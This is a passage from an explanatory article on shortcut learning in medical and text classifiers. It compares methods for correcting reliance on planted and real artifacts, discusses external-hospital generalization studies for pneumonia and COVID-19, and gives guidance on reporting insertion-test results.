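A rank correlation shows how well the full orders agree, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For the seven corrections, it works out as follows:

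| Datasets compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Decoy-MNIST and Plant | 0.71 |
| Decoy-MNIST and ISIC | 0.50 |
| DecoyDERM and Plant | 0.36 |
| DecoyDERM and ISIC | 0.14 |
| The two planted datasets | 0.61 |
| The two real datasets | 0.50 |

The rankings of the seven methods on planted and real datasets match only moderately, but the rankings on the two real datasets match each other no better than either matches the ranking on Decoy-MNIST. The match is weakest between DecoyDERM and ISIC, although both show skin lesions, so using the same kind of image doesn't ensure a similar ranking. With seven methods, any agreement value below about 0.79 could be due to chance.

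The scores also vary a lot between training runs. On Plant, four of the seven corrections had standard deviations above 20 points, while none exceeded 6 points on Decoy-MNIST.

The other two datasets are film reviews with a planted shortcut and Salient ImageNet, a set of ordinary photographs. They have fewer results, but the order from worst to best was the same on both: RRR, Smooth-RRR, Rand-R4 and Adv-R4. On Salient ImageNet, Ghitu and colleagues measured sensitivity to relevant and irrelevant regions instead of worst-group accuracy.

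RRR had a drawback that did not show up on the planted datasets. It raised average accuracy across groups by 28 points on Decoy-MNIST and 18 on DecoyDERM, but lowered it from 82.0% to 72.5% on ISIC, where it protected accuracy on the worst group while reducing it on the others.

Ghitu and colleagues also measured the ratio of the gradient's instability in the artifact's region to its instability in the rest of the image. Cert-R4 reduced this ratio from 1.50 to 0.02 on Decoy-MNIST and from 0.85 to 0.003 on DecoyDERM. On ISIC it fell only from 0.93 to 0.84, and on Plant it didn't fall, because the gradient became more stable by about the same factor inside and outside the artifact's region. This suggests that the method can separate the artifact from the task much better when the artifact is a neat planted mark than when it is real. Part of the difference may come from the masks, since those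 for ISIC are noisy and cover only some of the images.

Rankings of correction methods are unstable in general. Bell and colleagues examined published results for 22 methods and found that the best one on Waterbirds came second to last on NICO++. Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, while NICO++ uses natural photographs. Their explanation, however, concerns how much the spurious correlation adds to the difficulty of the task. They measure this by

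K = log [ P(labels | reweighted network) / P(labels | ordinary network) ]

K compares the probabilities that a reweighted network and an ordinary network give to the correct labels in the worst group. The reweighted network is trained with more weight on small groups, which discourages the shortcut. If it gives the correct labels twice the probability that the ordinary one does, K is about 0.7. Unlike a correlation coefficient, K also depends on how easily the network can learn the artifact and the task.

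Most of the benchmarks judged valid tended to rank methods similarly when their values of K were similar. Chest X-rays from CheXpert have a K of 1.35, very close to the 1.32 of the artificial Waterbirds images, while NICO++ has a K of −0.47.

Bell and colleagues also used the benchmark with the closest K to choose a method for a new dataset. For CheXpert, this was Citybirds, a version of Waterbirds with city and countryside backgrounds. The method that did best on Citybirds reached 73.95% worst-group accuracy on CheXpert's X-rays. The best method in hindsight reached 75.08%, and the method with the best average over all benchmarks reached 71.82%. An artificial dataset can therefore help in choosing a method for a real one, even when their images show unrelated subjects.

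### Injected shortcuts in text

Researchers can plant a shortcut in text by inserting a word. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, compared ordinary training with invariant risk minimization (IRM) on both inserted words and more natural cues. IRM needs training data from at least two environments, such as two hospitals or two websites, in which the shortcut has different strengths. It minimizes

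total loss = Σₑ [ Rₑ + λ (dRₑ/dw)² ], with the derivative taken at w = 1

Here *Rₑ* is the classification loss in environment *e*, and *w* is a number that multiplies all the network's outputs. The penalty is zero if making every output slightly stronger or weaker would not reduce the loss in any environment. A network that relies on a shortcut can't easily reach zero, because if the shortcut is right 90% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other, any fixed level of confidence in it is wrong for at least one.

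In one experiment, the researchers inserted "sun" or "moon" before common words such as "the" in book reviews, depending on whether readers had found the review helpful. The inserted word matched the label 70% of the time in one environment, 90% in the other, and never in the test. They repeated this with other words in news articles and film plots. In another experiment, they selected film plots so that length correlated with genre, without inserting anything.

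Biographies in which gender accompanies profession provided a natural correlation. In film reviews, actors' names were replaced so that Morgan Freeman appeared in positive reviews and Adam Sandler in negative ones. These names are also inserted, but a language model already has associations with them.

| Shortcut | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted word, book reviews | 11.7% | 67.2% |
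| Inserted word, news | 41.7% | 79.8% |
| Inserted word, film plots | 14.7% | 72.8% |
| Length, film plots | 20.9% | 70.1% |
| Gender, average of ten pairs of professions | 43.4% | 78.8% |
| Actor's name, λ = 10 | 73.9% | 74.5% |
| Actor's name, λ = 100 | 73.9% | 70.4% |

IRM beat ordinary training in all nine experiments with inserted words or selected texts, by 7 to 58 points, and for all ten pairs of professions in the biographies. This is good evidence that a result from inserted words can carry over to natural text. The biographies were not entirely natural, though, because the researchers resampled them to strengthen the link between profession and gender, reversed that link completely in the test, and changed a quarter of the training labels to make gender a more useful cue. They also raised IRM's penalty weight, λ, to 1,000.

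With the actors' names, whether IRM did better than ordinary training depended on λ and on the measure. At λ = 100, the value chosen for the inserted words, IRM was less accurate on a test set that mixed unaltered reviews, matching names and misleading names, but more accurate on reviews with misleading names alone (67.1% vs. 57.4%). It also overcorrected, making the network about 5 points more accurate on positive reviews that contained the "negative" actor than on unaltered positive reviews. A researcher who had tuned λ on "sun" and "moon" would not have expected this overcorrection.

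The strength of an inserted cue can also change which method performs better. In *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tied common words such as "and" and "the" to the labels of Amazon reviews. The cue followed its usual pattern in 90% of the training reviews and 10% of the test reviews. They compared their method, CFT, which tries to separate stable features from unstable ones, with SWA, a general technique that averages a network's weights over several points in training.

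| Strength of the inserted cue | CFT, F1 score | SWA, F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.4 | 59.8 |
| Four times | 42.4 | 41.2 |
| Eight times | 33.1 | 33.1 |

SWA was better with the original cue, and CFT was slightly better when the cue was four times as strong. When it was eight times as strong, they were nearly tied on this test set, although CFT kept a small lead on test sets where the cue was less often misleading. The texts, labels and networks were of the same kind throughout, so a ranking from one planted artifact may not hold even for a stronger version of it.

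### What planted artifacts are good for

A researcher who plants an artifact knows what the network could have used as a shortcut. In practice, the factors that link an artifact to a label are usually unobserved, which is the main reason Yu and colleagues give for injecting their own. The researcher can also change the artifact's strength while keeping everything else the same, and other teams can reproduce the artifact exactly.

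This makes planted artifacts a good test of whether a method works at all. If a correction can't stop a network from relying on a simple mark in a known place, even with perfect masks, there is little reason to trust it with band-aids. But a mark that is too strong can make the test unfair. RR-type penalties and A-ClArC might fail on bold text that dominates a network and still help with a weaker real artifact, as A-ClArC did with the "L" on ResNet-18. A method that fails should be tested again at a lower planting rate or contrast.

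Passing the check is weaker evidence because a planted mark is easy to separate from the disease. A method can suppress the mark without having to distinguish legitimate features from spurious ones. Real artifacts can share colours, edges and other features with lesions. Grunenwald and colleagues similarly describe the words they insert into text as controlled proxies for the more diffuse shortcuts in real writing, such as differences in style.

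Researchers can make planted artifacts more like real ones. They could paste 100 different band-aids into the training images of one class instead of repeating a single mark, so that the artifact varies in appearance but they still know what shortcut they planted. They could also choose which images to alter by a medical feature, for example by adding band-aids mainly to small melanomas, so that the artifact is correlated with evidence the network should use. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) takes this approach with simple numerical data. It generates three kinds of dataset that differ in how the shortcut relates to the other variables, and runs the same correction methods on each before turning to three real datasets.

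## What the test says about performance in use

A hospital wants to know how a network will perform on its own patients. Readers may draw any of three conclusions from an insertion test, each requiring different evidence.

| Claim | What the insertion test contributes | What else the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| The network responds to this artifact | A shift in predictions towards the target class | A sham insertion or a reference network, to rule out damage from the edit |
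| The network will fail on real images that contain the artifact | An estimate of the error rate, if the inserted artifact resembles the real one | Real images with the artifact from outside the target class, and counts of how often each class has it in use |
| The network is robust in a new setting | Very little: a large gap counts against the claim, but a small one can't establish it | Tests on unaltered images from other hospitals, scanners and patient groups |

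A network can respond strongly to an artifact and still classify the image correctly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They then took one image with the disease and one without, and swapped the small markers that label the left or right side of the body. For the image with COVID-19, the network's log odds of disease fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which is still a probability of about 99%. For the other image, they rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from a probability of about one in a million to just under 50%. With a cutoff of 50%, neither diagnosis would have changed.

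The researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, a control much like a sham insertion. Judging by their p-values, none moved the first image's score as far as the marker did, and only four moved the second image's score further. The markers clearly influenced the output for this pair, but we can't tell from one pair how many patients the network would misdiagnose.

### From the biased set to the clinic

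Every image in the biased set contains the artifact, so accuracy on that set is not a forecast for a clinic where few images do. A forecast has to weight the results by how often each class appears with and without the artifact:

accuracy in use = Σ P(c) × [ (1 − q_c) × A_c + q_c × B_c ], summed over all classes *c*

Here *P(c)* is the share of images that belong to class *c*, and *q_c* is the share of that class's images that contain the artifact. *A_c* and *B_c* are the network's accuracies on that class in the clean and biased sets. If the artifact is equally common in every class and the class mix matches the test set, the formula becomes

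accuracy in use = (1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × biased accuracy

The ResNet50 that Pahde and colleagues trained with a planted microscope circle had 87% accuracy on the clean set and 28% on the biased set. If 3% of a clinic's images contained the same circle, whatever the diagnosis, accuracy would be 0.97 × 0.87 + 0.03 × 0.28 = 0.852, a loss of 1.8 points, but the network would misclassify 72% of the images with the circle.

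The loss looks worse as a count of false alarms. If the clinic takes 10,000 images and 18% show melanoma, the other 8,200 do not, and 246 of those contain the circle. The network's false positive rate for melanoma was 2% without the circle and 85% with it. We would therefore expect about 368 false alarms, 209 of them from the 246 images with the circle, compared with about 164 if no images contained it.

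The clinic also has to estimate how common the artifact is. If 15 of 500 consecutive images contain it, the 95% interval for its true share runs from about 1.8% to 4.9%, so the loss in accuracy could be 1.1 to 2.9 points.

### When the artifact still accompanies the target class

The result changes if the artifact is more common in one class. The next table keeps the circle in 3% of all images but varies how many of those images show melanoma. It assumes that the network is 87% accurate on every class without the circle and recognises every melanoma with it. The network's accuracy on other lesions with the circle must then be about 12% for its overall accuracy on the biased set to be 28%.

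| Share of circle images that show melanoma | Accuracy on images with the circle | Accuracy on all images |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12% | 84.8% |
| 18% (independent of diagnosis) | 28% | 85.2% |
| 50% | 56% | 86.1% |
| 85% | 87% | 87.0% |
| 100% (as in training) | 100% | 87.4% |

The network is the same in every row. When about 85% of the images with a circle show melanoma, the shortcut does not lower accuracy on average, and above that percentage it raises accuracy. A hospital that monitored only overall accuracy would have no reason to suspect a problem. If it then started using the same type of microscope for every patient, it could move from the last row to the second, and accuracy on images with the circle would fall from 100% to 28%.

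Accuracy also depends on the class mix. In a screening clinic where 2% of lesions are melanomas, the same network would correctly classify only about 14% of images with the circle, if the circle were independent of diagnosis. Testers should therefore publish results for each class, so that a hospital can calculate the accuracy for its own class mix.

All these forecasts assume that a real artifact affects the network as much as an inserted one, and that images with and without the artifact are otherwise equally hard to classify. The second assumption can be checked only on unaltered images.

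### What a small gap leaves untested

If the gap is small and the insertion passed its checks, the network probably depends little on that artifact in the form the tester inserted. It may still depend on cues that nobody thought to insert. *Beyond Classification* (2026) lists cues that medical networks may use, including scanner-specific artifacts, acquisition protocols, image borders, background textures and anatomical context. Few of these are objects that a tester could cut out and paste into another image.

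Artifacts can do more harm together than separately, as the two cues in UrbanCars do. But testing every combination of the seven artifacts that Bissoto and colleagues labelled in skin images would take 127 biased sets, including those with a single artifact.

A new hospital may have different scanners, image processing and patients all at once. Chest X-ray studies from before 2022 show how much this can matter.

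### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest radiographs from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of images labelled with pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

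A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Much of the 0.931 came from telling the two hospitals apart. A trivial model that ranked images only by each hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861. Tested on one hospital at a time, the network had an AUC of 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

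They then varied the link between hospital and disease. They drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with 5% pneumonia overall, and trained a network on each group. The third column, which is not in the paper, gives the AUC that a model using only the hospital would reach in each group.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC from hospital alone | Network's AUC, same two hospitals | Network's AUC, Indiana |
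|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The balanced group produced the lowest internal score and the highest external one. A developer who chose by internal score would have picked the network that did worst in Indiana. However, Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so each Indiana AUC has a margin of error of roughly 0.09 to 0.10, and the order of the external scores is uncertain.

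An insertion test could have found part of this shortcut. The metal tokens that mark the side of the body often differ between hospitals, so a tester could paste them into other images. But other parts of the images also revealed the hospital. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. When they divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. A pneumonia network could ignore a pasted token and still use these other differences.

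The same problem can arise within one hospital. Mount Sinai's emergency department and inpatient wards used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. A network identified the department correctly for all 6,254 test images. The researchers noticed the visible differences, including inverted colours in the stored files, only after reviewing images by hand.

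### COVID-19 and what external tests can miss

DeGrave and colleagues studied an even stronger link. Early developers of COVID-19 detectors often took all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another, so a detector could use any difference between the sources to identify the disease. DeGrave and colleagues reproduced this design with positive images from an online collection, many of them cropped from scientific papers, and negative images from the NIH. They also built a second dataset with both kinds of image from the Valencia region of Spain.

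DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. They reported that AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 for one training set and from 0.995 to 0.70 for the other when the networks were tested on the dataset they weren't trained on. Guessing gives 0.5, so the networks lost about 47% and 60% of their advantage over guessing. Performance dropped even with the Spanish data, whose positive and negative images came from more similar sources. It also dropped for simpler networks and for networks tested with stricter labels that required visible signs of COVID-19.

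*Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) also reports high accuracy on familiar sources and poor accuracy on new ones. The drop was smaller in *An automated COVID-19 triage pipeline using artificial intelligence*, which reports an AUC of 0.925 on internal data, and 0.839 and 0.798 on two external sets. Haynes found a smaller drop when networks were first trained on other chest X-rays instead of ordinary photographs.

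Most of this evidence comes from stored images. In a 2021 article from the University of Washington's Allen School, DeGrave said it was safe to assume that clinical use of the COVID-19 models was "rare or nonexistent". The studies therefore show that the networks failed on data from other hospitals, but they don't show that the networks harmed patients.

A drop in performance at another hospital doesn't show what caused it. The patients may be harder to diagnose, or the two hospitals may define the disease differently. *Anatomy-Guided Hybrid CNN–ViT Model with Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Early Diagnosis* (2026), for example, uses CheXpert images to test a network trained on NIH radiographs. It processes both sets of images the same way, but the two datasets don't use identical sets of labels.

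A good score on external data does not rule out shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could detect a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both of their datasets. If either is linked to COVID-19 in both datasets, a network can use it as a shortcut and still pass the external test.

In a clearer example from Zech and colleagues, a network trained to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, could learn to detect the chest tube used to treat it instead. The network might do well at every hospital on X-rays taken after treatment, then miss the condition in patients who arrive at the emergency department without a tube. Adding tubes to X-rays of healthy lungs, or digitally removing them from X-rays of collapsed ones, could reveal this shortcut when tests on external data don't, which is a good reason to run both kinds of test.

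### Artificial changes and natural ones

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) studied whether robustness to artificial changes in ordinary photographs predicts robustness to natural ones. They evaluated 204 networks in 213 test conditions. The artificial changes included noise, blur, simulated fog and adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes calculated to cause errors. The natural tests used only unaltered images, such as those in ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set.

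Networks that do better on the original test set usually do better on the new one too. To separate robustness from general accuracy, Taori and colleagues calculated

effective robustness = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

where *acc₁* is accuracy on the original set and *acc₂* is accuracy on the new one. β(acc₁) is the accuracy on the new set that ordinary networks typically reach when they score *acc₁* on the original. If a network scores 76% on the new set and comparable ordinary networks score 74%, its effective robustness is 2 points.

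For networks with special robustness training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to noise, blur and similar corruptions, so one measure accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. The correlation with effective robustness to adversarial attacks was −0.05. Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped with several natural changes, and its benefits were small and inconsistent.

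Other researchers found more transfer in particular cases. Hendrycks and colleagues reported that training with artificially transformed images improved results on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects. Taori and colleagues confirmed a substantial gain on that set, measuring 11.2 points of effective robustness when they combined two such training methods. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) describes a way to select corruptions that predict natural robustness better than existing benchmarks do. Taori and colleagues had also found that brightness and blur were more predictive than most corruptions. But training networks on brightness changes or blur did not make them substantially more robust to new datasets, so a corruption that helps predict robustness doesn't necessarily improve it when used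 in training.

These results apply only indirectly to inserted artifacts. Noise and fog have no particular link to a label, whereas an insertion test targets a link that existed in the training data. A weak correlation between robustness to noise and robustness to natural changes in images therefore doesn't undermine a finding that a network responds to band-aids. But it suggests that passing even a long series of artificial tests is weak evidence that a network will perform well at a new hospital.

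### Vision-language models

Vision-language models can also take shortcuts through text. A model may answer a medical question from its wording, and inserting artifacts into the image does not test for this. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) argues that accuracy on common medical benchmarks overstates visual reasoning for this reason. Its training method contrasts an image with a similar real image that has a different label, instead of with an artificially altered copy. A tester could also use such pairs, by keeping the question the same, swapping the image and checking whether the answer changes.

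Real images can also depart from usual patterns in ways that inserted artifacts don't test. In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) tested vision-language models on unaltered images of rare anatomy and reported critical weaknesses. A model that relies on hands having five fingers could pass every test with rulers and band-aids and still wrongly describe a patient with six fingers on one hand.

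### Building correlations from real scans

Researchers can also create a known correlation without altering any images, by choosing which patients go into the training set. Trap sets do this for skin images. *SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) does it with breast MRI scans from more than 900 patients. The task is to tell scan slices that contain a tumour from slices that don't.

In the training and validation sets, all the slices with tumours came from patients with one property, and all the slices without tumours came from patients with another. In one version, every slice with a tumour came from a scanner with a 1.5-tesla magnetic field, and every slice without one came from a 3-tesla scanner. The test patients were a random sample, so this correlation did not hold for them. The baseline in the table has no deliberate correlation.

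| Property linked to the label | ResNet-50, validation | ResNet-50, test | Vision transformer, validation | Vision transformer, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (400 training patients) | 75% | 77% | 76% | 81% |
| Magnetic field strength | 99% | 52% | 99% | 55% |
| Ethnicity | 85% | 72% | 81% | 71% |
| Menopause status | 85% | 71% | 71% | 69% |
| Type of surgery | 70% | 74% | 75% | 77% |

With field strength as the shortcut, validation accuracy was almost perfect and test accuracy was close to chance. Won and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times with different patients and got the same pattern every time. A shortage of data doesn't explain the low test accuracy, because the field-strength version had 9,562 training images, and a baseline with only 6,490 reached 77% and 79% on the test set.

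Field strength affects the whole image, and Won and colleagues report that the two kinds of scan look the same to the eye. Someone searching for suspicious objects would not find this artifact and could not paste it into a clean image.

The type of surgery also matched the label perfectly in training, but test accuracy was only a few points below the baseline, probably because the type of surgery is hard to detect in the image. A perfect correlation is therefore not enough to produce a strong shortcut.

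Like trap sets, SpurBreast can't be used to certify a finished product. Its correlations are also stronger than those most hospitals' data would contain by accident, though the early COVID-19 datasets came close. Another version links the label to whether the image is upside down. Accuracy in that version fell from 100% to 52%, but the researchers flipped the images themselves, so it is closer to a planted artifact.

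### When the tests disagree

The most direct check on an insertion test is to compare the classifier's results on real images with and without the artifact, class by class. For example, a network might detect 85% of melanomas without ink markings and 60% of those with real ink, but still detect 82% of the unmarked melanomas after the tester adds ink to them.

The inserted ink accounts for 3 of the 25 points. The other 22 may arise because doctors mark lesions that are harder to diagnose, or because the network doesn't recognise the pasted ink. The tester can run a network trained without inked images on the real images of marked and unmarked lesions. If this network also does about 22 points worse on marked lesions, those lesions are probably harder to diagnose. If it does equally well on both groups, the insertion probably failed to reproduce the effect of real ink, or real ink comes with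 something else that misleads the original network.

| Insertion test | Real images with the artifact | Likely meaning | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gap | Accuracy is much lower | The shortcut probably causes errors in use | Whether the errors run towards the target class in both tests |
| Large gap | Accuracy is similar or higher | The artifact may still accompany the target class, or the inserted version may be too strong | Results for each class, and how closely the insertion matches real examples |
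| Small gap | Accuracy is much lower | The cases may be harder, or the insertion may have failed | A reference network on the same real images |
| Small gap | Accuracy is similar | There is no sign of a strong dependence on this artifact | Other artifacts, combinations and hospitals |

Without real images of melanomas with band-aids, the insertion test is the only available evidence about the most dangerous cases. The claim that the network will fail on them in use is therefore still a prediction, but even 20 new photographs of such melanomas would help to check it. If the test predicts that the network will miss half of them and the network misses none, the prediction is almost certainly wrong.

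If a classifier with a small insertion gap loses accuracy at an external hospital, the cause is probably something other than the tested artifact. If a classifier with a large gap stays accurate there, the artifact may be rare at that hospital or may accompany the same diagnosis as in the training data.

### How to report the result

A report should state which artifact the tester used, how they built the images, what controls they ran and how far the result applies. The limits belong beside the main result, because readers may otherwise take a score on artificial data as a forecast of performance in use. For example, Romei de Socio, Pozzato and Merlo (2026) write that their findings from *TRACTA*, a benchmark of artificial event sequences, do not establish generalization to new families of scenarios or readiness for operational use.

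If the gap is small, the report should give the largest loss that the data can't rule out. Readers can use a claim like "Band-aids lowered accuracy by 1 point, and a loss of up to 2.5 points is compatible with our data," but "The network is robust to artifacts" goes well beyond what the test can show.

Here is a model wording for a large effect, with invented numbers:

> We tested one finished network for reliance on band-aids, which appear only beside benign moles in its training data. We cut 100 band-aids from held-out images with hand-drawn masks and pasted one into each of 2,000 test images from all classes, without covering the lesion. The share of the 360 melanomas that the network classified as benign moles rose from 15% to 48%, an increase of 33 points (95% interval: 28 to 38). Patches of plain skin with the same size and position raised this share to only 18%. A dermatologist who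 did not know which images we had altered found no change in the correct labels. We had no real images of melanomas with band-aids for comparison. The network responds to band-aids like those we inserted. If real band-aids have the same effect and appear in 3% of melanoma images, we would expect about 10 additional missed cancers per 1,000 melanomas. We did not test other artifacts, combinations of artifacts, other scanners or other hospitals.
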